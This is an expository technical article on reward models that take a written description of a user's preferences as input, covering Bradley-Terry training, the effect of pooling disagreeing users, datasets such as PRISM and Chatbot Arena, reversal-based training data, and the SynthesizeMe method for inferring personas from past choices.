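# Reward models conditioned on natural-language descriptions of a user's preferences

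## From one reward for everyone to a reward that reads about the user

A reward model gives a response a score meant to reflect how much a person would like it. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler use is to sample several answers to the same question and keep the one with the best score. In both cases, developers use the reward model in place of human judges, who could not read millions of answers.

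An ordinary reward model scores a response by how well it suits people in general. One conditioned on a user description also takes as input a text about one person, such as a profile or a list of stated preferences, and scores the response for that person. The same answer about a drug can then score high for a nurse and low for a worried parent.

### Learning from comparisons

The training data are choices. Someone reads a prompt x and two responses, and picks one. Most reward models, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes them, turn scores into choices with the Bradley-Terry model. In its original form every item has a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as eʳ, where r is the reward, gives

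P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each is predicted to win 50% of the time. The higher-scoring response is predicted to win 82% of the time with a gap of 1.5, and 95% with a gap of 3. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes no predictions.

The scoring network is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which takes the model's internal state at the last token and returns a single number. Training runs both responses through the network and minimizes

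loss = −log σ(r(x, y chosen) − r(x, y rejected)).

This loss is large when the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one, and close to zero when the chosen one scores much higher. Lambert notes that developers commonly make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. The usual test is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the model scores the user's preferred response higher, and random guessing would get 50%.

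### What pooling does to disagreement

The loss does not account for who made each choice. Common practice is to fit a single reward function to everyone's comparisons, which gives a pooled model.

Suppose a question has a detailed answer A and a terse answer B, and that 60% of users like detail, with a reward gap of +1.5 in favor of A, while 40% like brevity, with a gap of −1.5. With gaps of this size, each user picks the answer they prefer 82% of the time. In the mixed data, A wins with probability 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.564, or about 56%. A single model trained on this data fits it best with a gap of ln(0.564/0.436), or about 0.26. It therefore scores the pair as nearly a toss-up, even though every user has a clear preference.

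A single reward model also predicts individual users' choices poorly. Always predicting A gives 56% accuracy, while a model that knew each user's group would reach 82%. The single model's average loss is 0.685, compared with 0.693 for pure guessing and 0.475 with the group known. More data would only make the estimate of A's 0.26 reward advantage more precise. Because that advantage is positive, a developer who picks the top-scoring answer gives A to everyone, including the 40% who dislike it.

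In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the model's input, including the identity of the person judging. They proved that, with unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, pooled Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit.

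Their example is a hypothetical college-admissions assistant with mostly high-income users. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who needed the grant. The voting analogy also implies that people who supply comparisons can have a reason to misreport their preferences to sway the result.

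Some disagreement comes from slips rather than differences in taste. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, cite agreement of about 65% between human annotators on pairs of responses, and they attribute much of the disagreement to context missing from the question, such as the asker's education or country. But two people with identical tastes who each slip 18% of the time, as in the example above, would agree on only 70% of pairs. Agreement also depends on which pairs are compared. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, measured 81% agreement between expert judges, excluding ties, on answers from models as far apart in ability as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. Information about the user can't remove disagreement caused by slips, so the ceiling in the worked example is 82% however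 good the profile is.

### Adding the user

The repair is to give the reward function one more input, z, which stands for the user. In the form used by Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the choice probability becomes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | z) = σ(r(x, y₁ | z) − r(x, y₂ | z)).

The loss stays the same, but the model can now fit +1.5 for one group of users and −1.5 for the other because z marks the group.

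Only the difference between two responses' rewards matters, so anything z adds equally to both cancels out. A description helps only if it changes how the two responses compare. For the same reason, we can't conclude that a user with a score of 3 is happier than another with a score of 2. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, found that their learned rewards had vastly different scales for different users, which makes it harder to train one system on all of them.

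The simplest z is a user ID with its own vector, called a user embedding, which the model learns from that person's choices. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this to personalize a chatbot directly, building each user's vector as a weighted mix of components that all users share. This doesn't work for a held-out user, a person none of whose data was used in training, because the ID is an arbitrary label that carries no information about taste and the model hasn't learned the weights for it. *PRISM-X* gives all such users the same generic vector, which captures common preferences, so the chatbot is not personalized for them.

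A second option is to compute the vector from past choices. Poddar and colleagues train an encoder that turns a few of a user's comparisons between responses into a vector, so adding a new user doesn't require retraining. However, the vector can't be read as a description in words, and the user has to compare some responses first.

The third option is to give the reward model a text description of the user. The same weights process the phrase "prefers short answers" whoever it describes, and the underlying language model learned what the words mean before it was trained on preference data. The reward model can therefore apply the phrase to someone absent from the training set, even someone who has never compared two responses and has only typed a sentence about themselves. However, the description may be wrong, or the model may not use it.

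Pitis and colleagues have a bound that keeps those two failures apart. Let Δ(c) be the true reward gap between two responses for a user whose real context is c, let Δ̂ be the model's estimate of the gap, and let ĉ be the description the model actually gets. Then

|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|.

The first term on the right is the error the model would make with a perfect description. The second is how much its estimate changes when the actual description replaces the perfect one. This is just the triangle inequality, but it shows that improving the model and improving the description are separate problems. In the extreme case where the description is "the preferred response is A", the model has nothing left to infer, and all the difficulty is in writing the description. A usable description has to be specific enough to settle comparisons and general enough to apply to new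 questions.

### Where descriptions come from and what they contain

Some descriptions come from the users themselves. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people for one text on their values and guiding principles and another on how an AI model should behave. But people may not know their own preferences well enough to put them into words, as Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*.

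A designer can instead write the description, or fill in a template from survey answers. Nam and colleagues do this for simulated users, with sentences such as "This user prefers helpfulness and honesty in the assistant's responses." That sentence is accurate because the simulated user is a scoring rule that the designer knows, but no designer can know a real person's preferences that directly.

A language model writes an inferred description from the user's past choices or conversations, but a choice between two responses doesn't show why the user made it. Someone who picked the longer, more cautious answer may have wanted length or caution, or may have agreed with what it said. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution.

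Finally, researchers can invent the person. A synthetic persona describes nobody real, and its use is to generate or label training data. (Ryan and colleagues apply the phrase "synthetic user personas" to their inferred descriptions of real users, which is a different thing.)

The content of a description can vary independently of its source. A style request ("keep it brief") specifies a property of the response, so the model only has to check for it. With a statement of values ("honesty and hard work matter most to me"), the model has to infer what such a person would want from an answer about, say, immigration. Demographics are even less direct evidence, because the model can use age or country only through the tendencies it associates with the group, and individuals often depart from those.

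A description can also be accurate but do little to distinguish one user from another. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities in an AI model, factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little spread. Knowing that someone values factual answers therefore tells you little about how they differ from other people. Ratings for whether the model should reflect the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so they are more useful for telling people apart.

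### The datasets behind the evidence

Much of the evidence on these models comes from five datasets, three with simulated users and two with real ones.

Poddar and colleagues built Pets as a toy case. GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals, and the task is to predict which of two sentences a user would prefer. Both simulated groups of users like birds best and rabbits least, but they rank dogs and cats in opposite order. The groups disagree on only one of the six possible pairings, so a method can score 100% by learning one fact about each user. A single model trained on both groups scored 95% on the full set, but this average hid a score of 63% on the dog-versus-cat pairs, where the model could only follow the larger group.

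Poddar and colleagues also built UltraFeedback-P-2 and UltraFeedback-P-4. They started from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 response pairs with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and used the scores to create simulated users. P-2 has two users, one who always prefers the more helpful response and one who always prefers the more honest response. The researchers dropped every pair on which the two agree or either is indifferent, which left about 4,000 pairs per user. P-4 has four users, one for each attribute, and about 7,500 pairs per user. Some of the users in P-4 can still agree on a pair.

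If both P-2 users label every pair, a pooled model cannot exceed 50% accuracy, and Poddar and colleagues' GPT-2 model got 49.8%. Nam and colleagues report 58% for a pooled model on their version of the dataset. They also describe P-4 users as caring about subsets of the attributes, whereas the original assigns each user exactly one attribute. The versions presumably differ in filtering or balance, so it isn't safe to compare accuracies across the two papers. In both versions, a short phrase fully describes a P-2 user's preferences, which makes these datasets an easy setting for text descriptions.

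Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) covers 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023, with 20 models and more than 13,000 users. Each record has an anonymized user ID but no profile, so any description of a user's preferences has to be inferred. Users averaged about two and a half conversations each, which is too few to infer a description for most of them.

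Ryan and colleagues therefore kept only users with at least five comparisons. They had a language model pick out the questions where personal taste could matter, then kept the pairs on which five LLM judges (language models that compare responses in words) disagreed most. This left 131 users, about 1% of the original number, with a median of seven comparisons each. They filtered this way to make the test hard, so scores in the high fifties are normal. The sample is also small, so the margins of error on most of their Chatbot Arena accuracies are around four percentage points, and many differences between methods are no bigger than that.

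PRISM is the richest of the five because it links what people write about themselves to the responses they later choose. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork platform Prolific in November and December 2023. Each participant first filled in a survey covering demographics, the importance ratings and the two free texts. They then held up to six conversations with a pool of 21 language models: two on any topic, two on something that touched their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening question, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The top-rated model continued the conversation, offering two responses per turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

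How researchers convert the ratings into pairs matters. After the first turn, both responses come from the same model and resemble each other, so their ratings are closer. Ryan and colleagues discard pairs rated less than 10% apart and apply their other filters, which leaves 723 users and 16,705 pairs. Their margins of error on PRISM are mostly between one and two points.

PRISM's sample leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. The models date from 2023, and Kirk and colleagues instructed them to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not drive the ratings. As a result, a stated preference for long, thorough explanations does very little to distinguish between responses in PRISM, even though length is one of the simplest things a user can ask for.

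## Making a reward model follow the description

A description of a user's preferences helps only if the reward model uses it. The standard method puts the description before the prompt and response without otherwise changing the model. Whether the description then affects the scores depends largely on the training data.

### The construction

The model's input is one string of text containing the description z, the prompt x and the response y. Pitis and colleagues, who use "context" for any text of this kind, open the string with an instruction to continue the conversation so that a reasonable evaluator would score it highly given the context. The context, the conversation and the response follow in that order. In the notation of Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, with z added, the score is

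r(x, y | z) = w · h(z, x, y),

where h is the language model's last hidden state, a vector of a few thousand numbers, and w is a learned vector of the same length. To train on one comparison, the developer runs the model twice with the same description, once per response, and applies the usual pair loss to the difference between the scores.

The vector w is the same for every user, so a description can affect the score only through h. In a language model, each token's state depends on all the tokens before it, so the words "prefers short answers" can change how the model processes every sentence of the response. Without this interaction, the description would add the same amount to both responses' scores and cancel out of the comparison.

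Early reward models of this kind were given descriptions of types of task more than of people. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on an open language model, describes a reward model that uses a different system prompt for each kind of preference data, so that it can replace several reward models that would otherwise conflict. The developers expected this to work because they started from a chat model that already followed instructions.

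The reward can also be computed from the probabilities the model gives to words in its vocabulary. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer Yes or No to whether a response satisfies a written principle, such as clarity. Their reward is log P(Yes) − log P(No). Both probabilities have the same normalizing constant, so it cancels, leaving (u_Yes − u_No) · h, where u_Yes and u_No are the model's output vectors for the two words. This is the same formula as before, except that w starts as the difference between these two vectors instead of at random. Scoring takes under a tenth of a second, compared with more than ten seconds for the reward models they tested that write out their reasoning first.

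### Why ordinary data teaches the model to skip the text

In most preference data, one response is better regardless of who is judging. Suppose this holds for 90% of pairs, and the preferred response depends on the description in the other 10%. A model that ignores the description can still reach 95% accuracy by getting the 90% right and guessing on the rest. Learning to use the description adds at most five points of accuracy, and it is harder than learning to recognize a good answer.

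Each pair also usually appears with only one description. If a user who likes brevity picks a short answer that is also more accurate, the model can reduce the training loss just as well by rewarding accuracy as by rewarding brevity.

A high score on a test like Preference Bench is very weak evidence that a model follows written criteria, because models can score nearly as well without them. Preference Bench is a synthetic test in which every pair of responses comes with a criterion. Pitis and colleagues ran it on Prometheus-2, a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model that its developers had fine-tuned on about 300,000 examples with criteria attached. Prometheus-2 scored 95.1% with the criterion and 95.0% without it. An ordinary 7B reward model built on Mistral, an open language model, scored 91.5% with the criterion and 89.4% without it.

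### Splitting the error in two

The bound in the previous section assumed that the user has one true context and that the model receives one description. Usually both are less definite. For example, a nurse asking about a drug may want clinical detail for work or a simple explanation for a relative, and the model has to weigh both possibilities.

Let p_c be the true probability of context c and Δ_c the true reward gap between two responses in that context. Let q_c and Δ̂_c be the model's estimates of each. Pitis and colleagues define the overall gap as the average over contexts, so that

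Δ = Σ p_c Δ_c and Δ̂ = Σ q_c Δ̂_c.

Now add and subtract Σ p_c Δ̂_c:

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p_c (Δ_c − Δ̂_c) + Σ (p_c − q_c) Δ̂_c.

Taking absolute values inside each sum can only make the right-hand side larger, which gives the bound:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p_c |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + Σ |Δ̂_c| |p_c − q_c|.

The sum on the left, the preference error, is the error that remains with the correct context, as in the simpler bound. The sum on the right, the context error, is large when the model gives the wrong weight to contexts that strongly favor one response.

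Suppose the nurse wants clinical detail with probability 0.7 and plain words with probability 0.3. The detailed response leads by 2 in the first context and trails by 1 in the second, so the true gap is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. The model gives each context a weight of 0.5 and estimates the gaps as +1.5 and −0.5, so its overall estimate is 0.5 and its actual error is 0.6. The preference error is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the context error is 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The bound is their sum, 0.9.

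The bound exceeds the actual error because the model underrates the detailed response in one context and overrates it in the other, and these mistakes partly cancel. With its 50/50 weights they cancel completely. Giving the model the true gaps while leaving the weights alone would still produce an estimate of 0.5 and an error of 0.6. Correcting only the weights would raise the estimate to 0.9 and cut the error to 0.2. (None of this would change the model's pick, since every one of these estimates favors the detailed response. The bound is about reward gaps, and a gap can be well off while the ranking is right.)

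Pitis and colleagues argue that if a model judges accurately once it has the right context, then most of the remaining problem is finding that context, and developers might do better to collect descriptions than more comparisons. They built a dataset to test whether models do judge accurately when given the right context.

### Pairs whose answer reverses

In their reasonable preference reversal (RPR) data, each pair of responses comes with two contexts that have opposite answers. One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Response A covers vitamin C, manganese and the origin of Hawaiian pizza in 1960s Canada, while response B covers sales, consumer choice and supply chains. Under the criterion that the essay should use verified nutritional facts and historical data, A wins. Under the criterion that it should consider the economic impact on the food industry,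 B wins. (Neither is a five-paragraph essay, but they fail equally.)

A second version of the data replaces each criterion with a scenario. In the pizza example, one student is writing for a nutrition class and another is preparing for a business studies competition. The model has to infer what each student needs.

Suppose each pair of responses appears under two contexts that reverse the preference, and a reward model ignores the context, giving the pair the same reward gap g both times. Its loss is −log σ(g) under one context and −log σ(−g) under the other. The average of the two is lowest at g = 0, where it equals 0.693, the loss from guessing, so the model has to use the context to do better.

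GPT-4 Turbo wrote nearly everything in the dataset. Pitis and colleagues gave it 42,000 prompts with no single correct answer and asked for two specific criteria and two good responses for each. The criteria had to come from different categories in a list of 40 and could not be direct opposites such as "short" and "long". GPT-4 Turbo then filtered its own output, with instructions to lean toward rejection, and about 11,000 pairs remained. The researchers judged 100 criteria examples and 100 scenario examples blind, and agreed with the labels on 97% of the criteria examples and 95% of the scenario examples.

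They then fine-tuned the Mistral reward model on about 34,000 comparisons, which took about eight hours on one GPU. About 20,000 came from RPR. For each pair they drew one of the two contexts at random, so the training data didn't necessarily include both sides of a reversal, but the responses alone didn't predict which would win. The remaining 13,333 were ordinary comparisons from UltraFeedback, with filler such as "Overall quality" or "N/A" as the context. These presumably preserve the model's ability to judge general quality when the context gives no guidance.

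| Model | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, no context | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| Mistral reward model, with context | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| The same model after fine-tuning, with context | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B), with context | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with context | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The scores of 98.5% and 96.2% are on new prompts, but the same procedure produced the training and test data. It also produced easy questions, because Pitis and colleagues aimed for unambiguous labels and accepted that this would make the answer fairly obvious once the context was known. In the pizza example, both the economic criterion and the matching response contain the words "economic" and "impact", so matching words would help a lot in choosing the right response.

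Multifaceted Bench is a better test of transfer. Pitis and colleagues built it from *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024), the paper behind the Janus models, by pairing responses written for the same prompt under different system messages. Fine-tuning on RPR raised accuracy on this benchmark by 11 points. Fine-tuning the same base model on 40,000 examples from Preference Bench's companion training set instead lowered it from 67.9% to 64.1%. That training raised accuracy on RPR criteria from 86.7% to 90.8%, so the model learned something about criteria from it, but much less than from the reversals.

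Results on real human votes are less impressive. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 single-turn comparisons from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4 guess a likely criterion from the prompt and the two responses. With that criterion, the fine-tuned model agreed with 78.1% of the votes and its base model with 79.3%, a difference well within sampling error. When GPT-4 could also see which response the voter had preferred, agreement rose to 90.9% for the fine-tuned model and 85.9% for the base. Fine-tuning therefore helped only when GPT-4 had seen the vote before writing the criterion. In terms of the bound, fine-tuning had reduced the preference error, but the context error remained.

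### Asking for bad answers

Another way to check whether a model uses the text is to ask for something no ordinary user would want. Pitis and colleagues added a context asking for low-quality responses and telling the model to rate them higher. A model that follows this context should reverse its usual choices.

The fine-tuned model agrees with 77.2% of Chatbot Arena votes when it has no context, so a complete reversal would lower its agreement to about 23%. It fell only to 51.8%, which means the text canceled the model's preference for good answers but did not reverse it. The base model changed much less, ending at 64.8%, while GPT-4 Turbo reached 39.3% and Llama 3 Instruct (70B) 35.2%. On Preference Bench the fine-tuned model came closer to a full reversal, at 29.3%, slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's 30.9%.

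They also tried a nonsense context, which declared a game in which responses should make no sense and ratings should be random. The target was 50%. The fine-tuned model scored 53.5% on Chatbot Arena and 54.2% on Preference Bench, against 66.7% and 80.8% for its base model. This test is harder to interpret because the context asks for nonsensical responses as well as random ratings. A model that scored the less sensible response higher would also be following part of the context, but it would land below 50%.

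In their profiles, real users ask for things that reward models tend to score low, such as a very short reply or a casual tone, though they don't ask for bad answers. The scores with the "bad answers" context suggest that such a request can affect a model's scores without outweighing its usual preferences.

### One profile for many questions

Each of RPR's criteria is written for a single question, whereas a user description must apply to every question. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 20 one-paragraph profiles and kept five that were stable and led to clearly different choices. One describes a user who wants precise facts without padding, and another describes a user drawn to storytelling and poetic language. GPT-4 Turbo then labeled the whole RPR test set according to each of the five profiles.

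Without any profile, the fine-tuned reward model matched 78.0% of the choices of the user who likes precise facts but only 37.0% of the storytelling user's, so its defaults evidently favor the first user. With the profiles, it reached 91.8% and 80.1%, and the average over all five users rose from 52.8% to 80.3%. That average is still far below the 98.5% for criteria, as one would expect when the model has to work out what a general profile implies for a particular essay.

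The researchers next hid the profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo infer new ones from a few of each user's choices. Average accuracy was 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with profiles inferred from two choices, 69.6% with eight and 76.2% with 32. Profiles inferred from 32 choices gave about 85% of the improvement that the true profiles gave. Those inferred from two choices gave about 40%, though with an error of nearly five points either way. For the hardest user to predict of the five, who likes practicality, inclusivity, humor and a good story, accuracy was only 60.5% with 32 choices and 67.2% even with the true profile.

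These numbers probably overstate how well the method works. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the true profiles, made the choices and inferred the new profiles, using the same prompt that had produced the originals. A real person's preferences may not fit in a paragraph written by GPT-4. The responses in each RPR pair also differ in clear ways, so each choice reveals more about the chooser than a choice between ordinary responses would.

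### Later tests of written criteria

Since 2024, researchers have studied the same ability as principle-following or rubric-based reward modeling. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes reward models that take written criteria as an extra input. The criteria may come from a person, another model or the reward model itself. They more often describe a good answer than a user, but the technical problem is the same.

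Test scores for these models mean little without a baseline from a model that never sees the criterion. Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 human-labeled pairs on principles such as accuracy, relevance and lack of repetition. Their model that reads the principle scored 91.6%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model, trained on similar data but given no principle, scored 89.5%, or about ten fewer pairs correct. Almost nobody wants more repetition or less accuracy, so a model that has learned general preferences gets most of these pairs right.

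The same paper has stronger evidence that the text makes a difference. On JudgeBench, which mostly tests correctness, the researchers replaced the principle suited to each category with "accuracy of information", and the model's score dropped from 76.3% to 70.9%.

The shortcut is smaller but still present in *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 200 principles on content, structure, tone, logic and style, trained an 8B model on 150 of them and tested it on the other 50. It scored 81.9%, compared with 71.3% for the model they started from and between 63% and 71% for three ordinary scalar reward models. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, but it was one of the four language models that had supplied the test labels. When the researchers removed the principles from both training and testing, the 8B model still scored 67.4%. Ten language models had written the responses, and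 those from the better models probably did well under many principles. The principles therefore added about 15 points on criteria the model had never seen.

Zhou and Li (2026) designed *RMGAP* so that a reward model can't score well by ranking responses the same way for every prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, they had language models write four responses in different styles, then a prompt for each response that makes it the right one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt requests a precise legal definition and another an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. A fixed ranking gets exactly 50% of pairs right and picks the best of four 25% of the time. The best of 24 reward models got 69.97% of pairs right and picked the best of four 49.27% of the time, even though each prompt states what the user needs.

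Unlike these tests, *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a long profile in which most lines are irrelevant to the question, as they might be in a real one. Its 288 user profiles combine 18 sets of answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs, with 16 combinations of style preferences. A full profile has about 200 statements of values and four of style. For each question, GPT-4o wrote answers with opposing stances and in varied styles, and the reward model had to choose the one that suited the user.

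The best of the six models reached about 75% accuracy with the full profile and more than 99% with only the relevant lines. The higher figure is partly an artifact, because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly from those lines. But it does show that the profile contained enough information and that the models failed to find or apply it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that inserting raw profiles doesn't close the gap, on a test where reward models score 70–75% without any profile.

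Ghate and colleagues also tested the models without a profile. The models tended to score secular values above traditional ones, and most tended to score long, formal answers higher. The gap between two responses' scores can be treated as a default plus a shift caused by the description. If the default favors the longer answer by 1 and the words "keep it brief" shift the gap by 0.8 toward the shorter one, the longer answer still wins. The model then ranks the answers wrongly even though the description changed the gap. This will happen mostly to users whose tastes are furthest from the model's defaults.

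When one answer fit the user's values and the other fit the user's style, all six models chose the style match more often, by 33 percentage points on average. The tendency remained when the profile was cut to four statements of each kind, so the number of value statements isn't the cause. The researchers counted the value match as correct, but it isn't clear that choosing style is a mistake, because the profile doesn't establish whether the user would rather read an opinion they share in a style they dislike or the reverse.

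Newer and larger models don't automatically solve the problem. *QEDBENCH* (2026) had language models grade university-level proofs under a general expert rubric and then under a course-specific one. The pattern of grades hardly changed, and the paper concludes that the graders rely on their own standards more than on the rubric. GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, gave one model's proofs an average of 0.93 under the expert rubric and 0.91 under the course rubric. The graders may be ignoring the change of rubric, but a proof that is sound by one rubric is usually sound by the other and should get the same grade under both. Only cases where the rubrics require different grades can distinguish these explanations, which is why RPR uses reversals.

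### Checking whether the answer flips

Some reward models take examples of a user's choices as context instead of a description. Hong and colleagues trained one on sets of one to 16 example comparisons. For each response it outputs a utility u and a confidence score. The predicted chance that response 1 wins is still σ(u₁ − u₂), but the confidence scores determine the certainty attached to that prediction, and the loss penalizes high certainty based on few examples. With the penalty at full strength, the loss on a comparison is lowest at a predicted probability of 2/3 when there is one example and 17/18 when there are 16. A pair loss without such a penalty pushes the probability toward 1 regardless of the number of examples. More examples also raised accuracy on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, from 60.5% to 70.8%.

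A reward model can fail to use examples, just as it can fail to use a description. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests for this directly by taking a case the model gets right and swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in some of the example pairs, while keeping the two candidate responses unchanged. The researchers use only swaps that reverse the correct answer under the dataset's own rules, and count how often the model's prediction reverses too. The same test would work for a written description, by replacing it with one that calls for the other response.

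A high flip rate doesn't prove that a model follows the description, because a model that changed its answer after any edit to the context would also score well. Zhou and Li test for this by writing each prompt in three wordings with the same meaning and counting how often all three produce the same ranking. They find that scalar reward models tend to balance accuracy and consistency, while models that generate their judgments as text more often achieve one at the expense of the other.

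## Inferring a description from past choices with a prompted model

Most users never write a profile, but anyone who has chosen between responses has left some evidence of their tastes. The simplest way to use that evidence is to show the choices to a language model and ask it to describe the person, which requires no training. A judge or reward model can then take the description as input alongside a new question.

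Ryan and colleagues see two main difficulties. A user has often made only 5 to 15 comparisons, and the reason for each choice is uncertain.

### Why one choice fits many descriptions

Given two responses, a language model can usually describe a plausible user who would prefer either one. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models pairs of responses and asked for a one-sentence description of a user who would prefer the chosen response, then of one who would prefer the rejected response. GPT-4o read each description and guessed which response it was meant to favor. With descriptions from Llama 3.1 (405B), GPT-4o guessed correctly 91% of the time, and its accuracy was only six points lower for rejected responses than for chosen ones. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence about the person who made the choice, because the model would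 have explained the opposite choice almost as convincingly.

People use background knowledge to narrow down the possible explanations for a choice. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that nobody thinks a student chose Brown University over Penn State because Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard Bradley-Terry model treats all such differences as equally plausible reasons. They instead have a language model list reasons for choosing each option, group the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and learn a user's preferences only along those. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, this predicted new choices better than using random dimensions. Chatbot responses look harder to capture this way, because the named dimensions accounted for about 6% of the variation between them, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas,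 films and wines.

Another remedy is to test each explanation on the user's other choices. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues had a language model propose principles to explain each comparison, such as "select the more polite output". They merged near-duplicates, tested each principle's predictions on every comparison, and kept the principles that were right more often than wrong. Leaving out the testing and filtering reduced accuracy more than any other change they tried.

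Findeis and colleagues also wrote a list of three principles for each of two Chatbot Arena users, based on 9 choices from one and 12 from the other. Each list improved predictions for its own user but not for the other. However, they tested the lists on the same choices they had used to write them, so it isn't clear that the lists would predict new ones.

### How SynthesizeMe works

SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, holds back some choices for testing. They put each user's conversations in order of time, use the first 50% to generate explanations and the next 20% to validate them, and keep the last 30% for the final test. The method has four steps for each user:

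1. **Generate explanations.** A language model reads a prompt and two responses, without knowing who the user is or which response won. It speculates about the user's tastes and predicts the choice.
2. **Keep the ones that predict.** Explanations that led to a wrong prediction are dropped. Ryan and colleagues repeat this on ten random subsets of the user's choices and keep the set of explanations that gives the best accuracy on the validation choices.
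3. **Write the persona.** In a single call, the model turns the surviving explanations and choices into a description, which Ryan and colleagues call a persona.
4. **Select informative examples.** The model explains and predicts the choices again, this time with the persona in its prompt. Ten more trials determine which past choices to show as examples.

The judge then reads the persona and the examples before comparing two new responses.

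Most users have too few validation comparisons to separate good explanations from lucky ones. The median Chatbot Arena user in the paper's data has seven comparisons, so the 20% held out for validation is one or two. If ten sets of explanations all led to random guesses, the chance that at least one would get two out of two right is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. The median PRISM user has 22 comparisons, which leaves about four for validation, and the chance that at least one of the ten sets would get all four right is still 48%.

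Dropping the wrong predictions also means that the choices that set this user apart are the most likely to be lost. Without information about the user, a model will mostly predict the response that people in general seem likely to prefer, so its explanations are kept when the user chose that response. The final prompt can recover a few of the lost choices, because it can include up to four past choices without explanations.

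Ryan and colleagues also optimize the prompt that asks for the persona, once for all users, without changing the model's weights (PLUS, by Nam and colleagues, trains the weights instead). A program proposes 20 instructions and 20 sets of sample personas, then tries combinations over 30 trials. It scores each combination by how much the resulting personas improve a judge's predictions for a separate group of users. Ryan and colleagues ran the optimization only on PRISM and reused the prompts on Chatbot Arena.

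Some of the winning instructions are odd. The one for Llama 8B has the model imagine it is a detective investigating "eerie and surreal events". The one for Llama 70B requires every persona to acknowledge "the user's struggles with pessimism and hopelessness", which presumably came from one PRISM user's conversations. The same instruction mentions a need for "personalized and interactive responses" and a taste for "contemporary and modern approaches". Both phrases appear nearly word for word in a persona that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for a PRISM user who had talked about recipes, a television series and organized religion, so part of that persona probably describes the prompt rather than the user.

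### How filtering shapes the benchmark

Ryan and colleagues test all this on PersonalRewardBench, the filtered versions of Chatbot Arena and PRISM described earlier. Requiring at least five comparisons per user cut Chatbot Arena's 33,000 comparisons to 10,092, and the taste filter cut them to 3,927. The agreement filter, which dropped pairs on which all five LLM judges agreed, left 1,338, about 4% of the original.

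The taste filter used GPT-4o-mini to label whether two reasonable people could disagree about which response was better. These labels matched the researchers' own 83% of the time. The filter removed, for example, a request to sort seven numbers. The agreement filter removed a request for films similar to the video game Factorio, presumably because one answer was much better than the other, even though the request is clearly a matter of taste.

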